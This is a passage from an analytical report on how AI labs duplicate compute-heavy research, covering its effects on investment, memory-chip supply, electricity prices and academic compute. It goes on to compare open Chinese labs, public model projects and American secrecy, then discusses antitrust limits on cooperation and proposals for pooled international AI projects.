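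| Code with good automatic tests | Small model first, large one for failures | The tests catch most mistakes |
| Long accounting or IT tasks | Large model | One early mistake can spoil the result, and repairs are expensive |
| Original research, design and complex freelance projects | Large model with close human review | Even the best models often fail |

The evidence is strongest for the easiest and hardest tasks, and the boundary between them moves quickly. In spring 2025, the best model had just passed the average accountant on Mercor's tasks, and just over a year later several models scored at or near 100%. Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that job. A task that needs the largest model today may need only a small one in a year or two, so a buyer who can wait will often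 be able to do the same work with much less compute.

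## What else could the money, chips and power do?

When a lab saves compute by sharing research or using smaller models, society benefits only if somebody makes good use of the money, chips or power freed. AI has clearly drawn memory chips away from phones and computers. The evidence that it has drawn money away from other investment is much weaker, and its effect on electricity bills varies by place and year.

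### Money

Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds up what American businesses spend on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, it equaled 2.5% of US output, about twice the 2009–2024 average of 1.3%. The total includes office laptops and phone networks, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of the AI boom. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that increase is roughly $360 billion a year.

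Part of the increase in spending comes from higher prices. In April, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of spending to more expensive chips, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). That $25 billion is mostly a transfer to chip makers.

One kind of investment crowds out another when it makes borrowing, labor or materials too expensive for other investors. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports an attempt by Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle to measure this effect. They found that AI companies' borrowing had raised other firms' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and had perhaps reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion. They put AI investment for the year at about $600 billion, so by their estimate, every $60 of it displaced only about $1 of other investment through borrowing.

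Rindels and Mericle also found that data centers crowd out other construction. Gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on non-tech projects, so builders move workers and equipment to data centers. Companies that pay for AI may also cut back on other software, but that changes what they buy more than how much they spend.

The effect on borrowing could grow. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the global economy* that AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, about 8% of all bonds issued by non-financial companies, up from 4% in 2023. They also found that total investment was higher in countries better prepared to use AI, and concluded that business investment had not grown at the expense of housing or public projects. The higher total is weak evidence for that conclusion, because those countries may invest more for other reasons, and a country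 can invest more in total while building fewer homes.

Other figures are more consistent with crowding out. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computer and communications equipment was up 61% while investment in other equipment fell 17%, according to a research note quoted by Fortune (2026). Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that all the growth in public companies' capital and research spending came from the largest firms that were positive about AI. But tariffs or weak demand could also have held back other investment.

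In CPA Practice Advisor's *Is AI Distorting the Economy?*, the economist Caroline Freund argues that firms invest at extraordinary levels because they fear falling behind, and that this spending crowds out housing, manufacturing and infrastructure. She may be right about the motive, but Goldman's estimate suggests that crowding out through higher borrowing costs has been small so far.

### Memory chips

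AI servers, phones and laptops all need DRAM, the memory that holds data while a processor works on it. New memory factories take years to build, so in the short run manufacturers can supply more to AI companies only by supplying less to others. In *Forecast*, a March report from the research firm Gartner, Pant (2026) expected supply to fall 6.3% short of demand in 2026. Pant predicted that manufacturers would shift production to AI servers and that phones and PCs would end up with 7% less memory.

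DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments rose only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high. At the previous year's prices, the same chips would have cost about $44 billion instead of nearly $200 billion. Some of the difference reflects a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory, but most of it is probably a transfer from buyers to manufacturers.

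Society loses the devices that people no longer get. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecasts that the average phone will cost $581, up 27.6% in a year. IDC's figures imply that manufacturers will ship about 210 million fewer phones than in 2025. The cheapest phones are disappearing fastest, with shipments of phones under $100 down almost 60% in the second quarter, while IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 1.3% over the year. The people least able to afford a more expensive phone therefore lose the most.

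These full-year forecasts don't separate the effect of AI from other reasons for weak phone sales, but other forecasts also show large drops. In *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, Wang (2026) forecasts that shipments of the main processors for phones will fall by nearly 20% in 2026. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that PC shipments would fall by 10.4% and PC prices would rise by 17%.

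S&P Global's *Electronics Supply Chain Outlook* (2026) forecast that new production capacity would make a significant difference only from 2027. But Samsung's finance chief expects the chip shortage to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026).

### Electricity

Data centers use about 4.5% of US electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects their share to reach 9.5–15% by 2030 (Marshall, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026).

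New demand can lower electricity bills as well as raise them, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. It pays 4 cents per kWh for fuel and $80 million a year for power stations and lines, so it must charge 12 cents per kWh. A data center then plans to buy another 250 million kWh a year. If the existing equipment can supply it, the price falls to 10.4 cents. If the utility needs new equipment that costs $40 million a year, the price rises to 13.6 cents. If the utility builds that equipment but the data center never opens, existing customers pay 16 cents.

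In recent years, the first case seems to have been more common. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data center growth lowered the average US household's electricity rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, which could bias a direct comparison of states. To avoid this, they used the length of interstate highway that the government planned for each state in 1947. Telecoms companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those highways, which attracted data centers. Once the analysis accounts for population and economic output, the plan shouldn't affect today's electricity rates in any other way.

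The link between highways and data centers is fairly weak, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two of the three researchers also work for EPRI, which gets much of its funding from utilities. A Georgia Tech working paper found the opposite, a small average increase in rates in some US counties after their first data center opened, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

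Newer figures from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, look more like the two expensive cases. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. Its independent market monitor calculated that, through these auctions alone, data centers accounted for 9% of the wholesale price of power in the first seven months of 2026, or about 1 cent per kWh. Over the last four auctions, data centers added $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges. Most of the cost came from forecasts of demand. In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers was for ones that nobody had built yet. These figures all come from Utility Dive (2026).

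In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in Texas were completed by 2030. In a representative case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Allowing new gas power stations near the data centers would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents. Developers often abandon announced projects, so the real increase could be much smaller.

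The EPRI study and the figures from PJM and Texas can all be right, because they cover different conditions. Watten and colleagues studied a period of modest growth and warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

### Chips for science

University researchers have very little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 229 researchers and examined thousands of conference papers, found that the median accepted paper also used four GPUs.

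The Olmo 3 project described earlier used 8.34 million chip-hours, which would take about 238 years on four H100s. Most academics therefore can't study how to train a large model from scratch, and only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined dealt with pretraining.

It is harder to tell how much science this prevents. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce papers that are cited more often, but those institutions may also attract better-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a less favorable conclusion about extra hardware. It covers language-processing papers and measures the most powerful hardware each one reports, not how long the researchers used it.

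Researchers have not always named compute as their main problem. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, more respondents considered talent important to a project's success than considered compute important. *Resource Democratization*, based on more than 500 responses, found few differences between academic and industry researchers on this question. But researchers with only four GPUs learn to choose problems that fit on them, and surveys don't count the experiments they might have proposed with more.

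Public programs help on a small scale. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every eight hours in the third quarter.

Universities are also losing people. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes a study which found that young AI researchers at leading universities had been moving to company labs, where they produced less novel exploratory work. More chips for universities might persuade some to stay, but companies could still pay them more.

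### Who would get what a lab gives up?

In the earlier illustration, five labs that shared the common half of their exploration saved about 1.1 million H100e. That would be more than 1,200 chips for each of the 900 teams and educators in the US pilot. But the labs would have no reason to give the chips away, and would probably use them to serve customers or run new experiments, since Anthropic was recently paying a premium for short-term compute. If a lab ended its lease instead, the cloud company would rent the chips to the next customer, which might be another lab.

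If labs instead canceled orders for chips that hadn't been made yet, memory manufacturers could supply memory for more phones and laptops, and utilities would need fewer new power stations. Investors would have more money for other things, though they might just buy shares in another technology company.

Medical and climate researchers would benefit mainly through lower prices. A research group with $1 million can rent 500,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. If less demand from the labs cut the price to $1.60, the group could rent 625,000. It would still need someone to provide the $1 million, and clinical trials would still need patients and doctors.

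A government that wanted scientists to have more compute could buy it directly. Renting ten thousand H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million, roughly 0.6% of Anthropic's likely compute bill for 2026. That would help scientists whether or not the labs stopped repeating each other's work. Ending the duplication would not move money to medicine or climate research, so critics who want it spent there need to argue for a policy that does.

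### Is the industry building too much?

Resources spent on data centers that sit empty could have done more good almost anywhere else. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that companies will build more data centers than customers need, as they did with railroads and internet networks. MacCarthy expects a contraction large enough to damage the wider economy and thinks the US government has no good tools to prevent it.

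MacCarthy accepts that data centers are scarce now. According to a Morgan Stanley forecast cited in the article, demand for capacity will exceed new supply by 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 18 gigawatts in 2028. If the forecast is right, a glut is unlikely before 2029.

Companies that rent out chips say they can't meet demand. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave is largely sold out through 2027 and that its prices for older Nvidia chips rose by 30–50% in one quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use and charged customers 20% more to renew expiring capacity.

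Prices and use are better evidence of a shortage than waiting lists. The television host Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive had told him the company was ten times oversubscribed for 2027. But a customer who needs 1,000 chips might ask several suppliers for them, and each supplier would count the full request. Utilities already have this problem with "phantom" data centers, where a developer asks several utilities for the same power.

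Even when labs have booked all the available capacity, their users may not pay enough to cover its cost. OpenAI, one of CoreWeave's leading customers, still spends far more than it takes in. If investors became less willing to cover such losses, demand for chips could fall even as people used AI more. The December reports of unsold servers are more recent than CoreWeave's and Oracle's results, but it is too early to tell whether the shortage is ending.

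Competition could produce a glut even if every lab forecasts total demand correctly. Suppose four labs each expect to win 40% of the market and build enough capacity to serve that share. Together they could serve 160% of the market. Renting spare chips to each other, as labs already do, wouldn't create customers for the extra 60%.

### Chips lose value faster than railways

Railroad and fiber-optic companies also built too early, and many of their investors lost money. But tracks and cables last for decades, so later companies could still use them. AI chips become outdated much sooner. At the 30% yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a company that spends $100 on chips three years before it needs them could have waited and bought the same computing power for about $46, so it loses $54 plus interest. A company that lays a cable three years early loses only the interest, about $23 at 7% a year,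 if the cost of laying cable stays the same.

Recent price increases for older chips show that a shortage can outweigh this loss of value for a while. In a glut, the same chips would probably lose their customers first, because they use more electricity per calculation. The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would keep more of their value, since their owners could install newer chips. But if a data center closed permanently, other electricity customers might have to pay for the lines and power stations a utility had built for it.

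Most surplus chips would probably still be used, because running a chip costs far less than buying it. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $0.9 billion a year to operate. That works out at roughly 11 cents an hour for each H100e, if the data center holds as many chips per gigawatt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025. An owner with no better offer would gain by renting out its chips for anything above that. A university department with $100,000 could rent 57 chips for a year at 20 cents an hour each, compared with fewer than six at $2.

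## What have AI developers shared so far, and what stops them sharing more?

Chinese AI labs publish much of what they learn, and a few public projects publish almost everything. The leading American labs publish far less, though they warn each other about attacks and dangerous uses of their models. Comparing Chinese and American labs is the closest thing to a natural experiment on sharing versus secrecy, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

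### China's open labs

Nathan Lambert is an American researcher who has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026), he argues that Chinese labs save money by reading each other's technical reports. Most development compute goes to exploration, so a lab that explains in detail what worked can spare its peers many tests of ideas that might fail.

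AI labs do use each other's work. DeepSeek published the design of its V3 model in December 2024, and Moonshot AI started from that design when it built Kimi K2, released seven months later. This narrowed Moonshot's search for a design, but the company still ran its own experiments, which led it to halve the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate each token to the others.

Moonshot also published a way to use Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters, in large training runs. It reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard method. Z.ai used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model five months later. Muon came from Keller Jordan, an American researcher who had posted it online, so labs in any country could have used it.

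Developers keep other work private. Lambert says that companies often turn open-source tools into better internal versions, and that nobody has published a complete recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on the type of model most Chinese labs build. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert's account of visiting most of the leading developers, reports that labs also create many of their own training exercises because they consider the ones on sale in China poor. Several labs are probably building similar exercises.

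China also has more companies training general models. The delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi have both built their own, whereas Lambert thinks similar American companies would buy a service. Each Chinese lab may therefore repeat fewer experiments, but more final training runs may be repeated across the country.

The labs had practical reasons to be open. When a company publishes a model, outside developers find faults in it, and the company can still keep a version adapted to its own products. Lambert found that competing labs respected each other and showed little of the hostility common between American labs. But a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that the rivalry was real and that people might have hidden it from a visitor.

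### Other reasons they keep up

The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, although their developers have much less compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. Sharing could help explain the small gap, but so could distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

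Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

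DeepSeek collected only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. Copying Claude therefore seems unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek's success. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges from accounts it caught, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which may have been more useful than the number of exchanges suggests.

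American officials and companies attribute much of the small gap to distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American AI developers, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony and a White House official's statement that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. The Forum's members want protection from distillation, so they have an interest in emphasizing it.

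A rough calculation shows why the effect of sharing is hard to isolate. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American lab's compute and is four months behind. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, the delay reduces what the Chinese lab needs by about 30%. It must still make its compute go seven times as far. If distillation accounts for a factor of four, peers' reports and everything else together need to account for a factor of only 1.8. If distillation accounts for the full factor of seven, the other sources need not have contributed anything.

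ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also complicates the idea that sharing is decisive. It keeps its best models closed, yet Lambert reports that all the other Chinese labs fear it. ByteDance has more money than most of them and can read their reports without publishing its own. Sharing could still be useful, but ByteDance's success shows that a company can benefit from it without contributing.

The Chinese examples make it likely that sharing saves some experiments, but they don't show how many.

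### Public and joint projects

Public projects share more than Chinese companies do. Many also release their training data and code, and sometimes their records of failed runs.

BLOOM was an early attempt to build a large model this way. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the project that developed it, and the French government provided a supercomputer. The researchers released BLOOM in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters and support for 46 human languages. They also published a log of hardware failures and other problems, which helped other developers prepare for similar ones.

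On English tests, BLOOM did worse than GPT-3, a model of almost the same size from 2020. BLOOM's training took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while PaLM, which Google had announced three months before BLOOM's release, took more than six times as much. BLOOM also had too many parameters for the amount of text its developers trained it on. DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law in March 2022, a few weeks after BLOOM's training began. Earlier publication might have led the BLOOM team to train a smaller, better model with the same compute.

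Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released two language models, both called Apertus, in September 2025. The larger one has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. It scored about the same on general language tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then more than a year old, but was weaker at mathematics and programming.

Ai2's Olmo 3 followed in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used some distillation, so even a fully open project benefited from stronger models. Olmo 3 was still well behind the best closed models.

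Ai2 has since gained more compute from a new cluster, which its *Open by design* (2026) says was paid for with part of a $152 million award. Nvidia contributed $77 million of the award and the US National Science Foundation the rest. The whole award would have covered Anthropic's compute bill for about a day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Ai2 argues that each hour of its compute is worth more because other labs can reuse the results. Most of its examples show Ai2 improving its own models or academics studying them, so they don't show how much compute another developer saved.

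OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European universities, companies and computing centers, began work in 2025 and planned to finish its main models by 2028. Its early releases were mainly data and small test models, so comparing them with frontier models would be unfair.

| Project | Money or compute | What others can use | Standing on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | About 1.1 million A100-hours, worth roughly €3 million | Weights, code, logs and much of the data | Below GPT-3, from two years earlier |
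| Apertus | About 6 million chip-hours for the larger model | Weights, code, data recipes and intermediate versions | Near Llama 3.1 70B on general tests |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million H100-hours, including experiments | Weights, code, data and intermediate versions | Near the best open models of its size |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million, plus time on public supercomputers | Early data sets and small models | Too early to compare |

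### Open or just underfunded?

Small budgets could explain most of the gap. In the earlier illustration, GPT-4.5's final run used 60,000 chips for 120 days, or about 29 times Apertus's chip-hours. If tenfold more compute adds 5 to 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 29 times as much would add about 7 to 16. Llama 3.1 70B scored 12 points below GPT-4.5, so if Apertus was about as good as Llama, the difference in compute could explain those 12 points. GPT-5 scored another 12 points higher, largely because OpenAI had added reasoning training.

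DeepSeek's R1 is also evidence that a model can be open and still come close to the frontier. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed description of its training, and the model scored within about three points of OpenAI's o1.

Developers that publish their training data must be able to defend using it, which can limit what they train on. The Apertus team, for example, left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. Public projects also serve many groups. BLOOM and Apertus were trained partly on languages other than English, so English benchmarks understate what their funders got for the money.

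### One shared base model

Chinese labs could save more if they all built on a single base model. Lambert thinks they are unlikely to do so because a lab gets the best results by developing its model, data, software and hardware together and changing them all quickly. A shared model would force each lab to accept choices that suit someone else's chips or customers, and to wait for the next version. Companies make private versions of open-source tools for the same reason.

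Lambert nevertheless expects companies to share the cost of open models eventually. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argues that models near the frontier will soon cost billions of dollars instead of millions, while selling access to them will become more profitable. Fewer companies will then give away their best models. Nvidia is paying for the Nemotron family of open models, but it could stop if those models competed with its biggest customers or if its chip profits fell.

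In a consortium, each member might pay a tenth or even a fiftieth of the cost of a frontier model. If development costs $2 billion, 50 equal members would pay $40 million each. Members could also influence decisions such as the model's size, and get early access so they can prepare their own software.

But a company that paid nothing could still download the finished model. Joining would make sense only if early access and a say in the design were worth more than $40 million. If too many companies waited for others to pay, each member's share of the cost would rise and more members would leave. Limiting the model to members would solve this problem, but the model would no longer be open.

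Lambert also admits that his first instinct is that a consortium would fail, because good models require focus and a consortium would try to please everybody. His argument is strongest for companies that need an open model but don't sell models themselves. It is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be paying to create a free competitor.

### What secrecy is worth

Leading American labs used to publish much more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, data and training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held back important papers on generative AI for six months.

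Developers can also turn away from openness quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open models the path forward in July 2024, but less than two years later Epoch AI reported that Meta was backing away from that strategy. Epoch also saw signs that Alibaba was releasing more closed models. Baidu had moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. These companies change their policies as their competitive position changes, so China's labs may not stay as open as they are now.

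A lab may keep a valuable method secret, even when sharing it would save its rivals a great deal, because sharing would give up the lab's lead. Suppose the method costs $500 million to find, and each of four rivals would spend the same amount to find it independently. Sharing it would save the rivals $2 billion. But if the method gives the lab a four-month lead worth $1 billion a month, sharing it would cost the lab $4 billion.

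The rivals could offer to buy the method, but $2 billion wouldn't be enough. They might pay more if they expected to earn the other $2 billion themselves. But once all five labs had the method, competition would lower prices, and much of that money would go to customers. Sharing could then be good for society even though the labs couldn't agree on a price.

A lab has less to lose by sharing a method if it is already behind or if the method doesn't affect its sales. DeepSeek fits this pattern. It is the most respected technical lab in China but, in Lambert's view, poorly placed to win commercially.

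### What American rivals do share

The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel for sharing between American labs. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company is a member.

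The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have used an agreement between them to share safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They have also used it to develop test data for dangerous requests about biology and cyberattacks. If six companies use one set of tests, five may avoid building their own. But the agreement doesn't cover experiments to make models more capable, which use far more compute.

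In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. This was new for direct competitors, but neither shared its training methods or unreleased models with the other.

The labs have started to cooperate a little more because of distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Meserole later testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing detection, and that they had not discussed how to respond. All of them would gain from stopping distillation, so fear of antitrust law probably prevented useful cooperation in this case.

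### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

Antitrust law usually treats joint research more leniently. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason to companies that sign a contract for a joint research venture. If they also notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

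The Act covers experiments, tests of prototypes and exchanges of research data. It does not protect agreements to divide markets, or exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't require. Felstead focuses mainly on safety research, but the Act's definition of research doesn't depend on its purpose, so labs could probably use the Act for a project meant to save compute.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment |
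|---|---|
| Joint safety tests or shared benchmarks | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Contract for joint research, possibly with shared chips | Rule of reason, with more risk if most leading labs join |
| Exchange of release dates or pricing plans | Risky, because it can help companies collude |
| Agreement that one lab serves businesses and another consumers | Illegal per se |
| Agreement to delay or stop development | May be illegal per se |

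The Act also does not protect a promise to stay out of other research, unless the promise is needed to protect the venture's secrets. This exclusion matters more for duplication, because labs could agree to run an experiment together, but agreeing not to repeat it privately would be legally riskier. Members of Japan's research consortia often ran private programs alongside the joint ones. If labs did the same, a pool could lose much of its saving.

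The number of labs in the project would also matter. Government guidelines withdrawn in December 2024 said that officials would normally leave a joint research project alone if at least three independent rivals could do comparable research. Two of the five largest labs could have pooled their research and left three competitors, but adding a third lab would have left only two, unless officials also counted smaller or Chinese labs. The government has asked for comments on replacing the guidelines.

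The Just Security article says the Act rarely suits urgent security work, because researchers may need to talk to a competitor before anyone can draft a contract. Getting an advance opinion from officials often takes months. These delays would matter less for a research pool planned a year ahead. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over new exemptions suggests.

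### Agreements to slow down

An agreed pause is much riskier because competitors would be promising not to supply a product. Felstead compares several kinds of pause. A lab that pauses on its own makes no agreement, and labs that pause because a law requires it are safe. A contract between labs to pause whenever a model fails a safety test could be illegal per se. If each lab instead signed a separate contract with the same independent auditor, the labs would have a better defense, but one lab's failed test would still stop its rivals' work.

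A court might also refuse to consider whether a pause made people safer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court could treat AI differently because the possible harm is much greater, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. The monitoring and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

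Even talking about a pause has led to a lawsuit. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim that this could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

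Members of both parties introduced a bill in July that would protect some cooperation on security, including coordinated delays. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Under the July bill, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce listed risks, such as AI help with biological weapons or the theft of a model. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The bill would not protect a research pool meant to save money.

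A broader exemption faces strong opposition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading labs' profits.

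### Law or money?

The Just Security article calls fear of antitrust law a central reason that labs don't cooperate more on safety. Its authors have a stake in that claim because they helped develop the proposal behind the July bill, but Meserole's testimony supports the claim in the case of distillation.

Antitrust law is a much weaker explanation for secrecy about how labs make their models more capable. A lab that independently publishes its failed experiments makes no agreement with anyone, so Section 1 would not normally apply. Chinese labs share most of their methods this way, and American labs once did too. An exemption could make a formal research pool less risky, but a lab would still join only if it expected to gain more from its rivals' secrets than it lost by sharing its own.

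## Would one pooled project be faster?

Secrecy and antitrust law limit what labs share voluntarily, so several researchers have proposed that governments combine AI development in a joint project. This could speed up research considerably if labs learn little from each other now. But most of these proposals put other goals ahead of speed, and a project that lost much of the industry's funding could be slower than the competing labs.

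### What the proposals would pool

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, describe what such a project might involve. The government would start it, combine private companies' compute under one organization, and spend as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. Of the main designs for a pooled project, this one is most clearly meant for speed.

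Europe's best-known proposal for a pooled AI project is named after the physics laboratory CERN. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes an institution with a budget of €30–35 billion for its first three years. European countries would pool money, researchers and compute, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada could join them. The institution's main purpose would be to make AI trustworthy. The think tank wants it to be able to advance the frontier eventually, but not necessarily from the start.

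*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, proposes a coalition of mid-sized powers that are each too small to stay at the frontier alone. Members would share data centers, researchers, expert-labeled data and the pretraining of large models, which companies in each country could then adapt. The aim is sovereignty, because countries that rely on American or Chinese models could lose access to them. The memo notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That number overstates the available talent, since it includes people from those countries who may be happy at American labs.

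Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a different precedent, Intelsat, which countries founded in the 1960s to own a global network of communications satellites. Like those satellites, AGI would have mainly commercial uses. The philosopher William MacAskill turned the idea into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

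Those larger runs would speed up AI, but MacAskill wants them mainly so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. He says he would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for that control. According to a note in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

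The two European designs would also reduce duplication less than their names suggest. They would cost less than a separate national program in each member country. But they would not merge any of the five largest labs, so if they succeeded, the world would have one more frontier developer repeating the others' experiments.

In December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched a small project, the European Future AI Initiative, which combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than two weeks.

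The United States is supporting many companies instead of one project. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* that the government plans to name more than two dozen firms national champions to help them sell abroad. President Trump has also been open to partial public ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026), but a government stake in several labs would not by itself make them share research.

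### What Apollo-scale spending could buy

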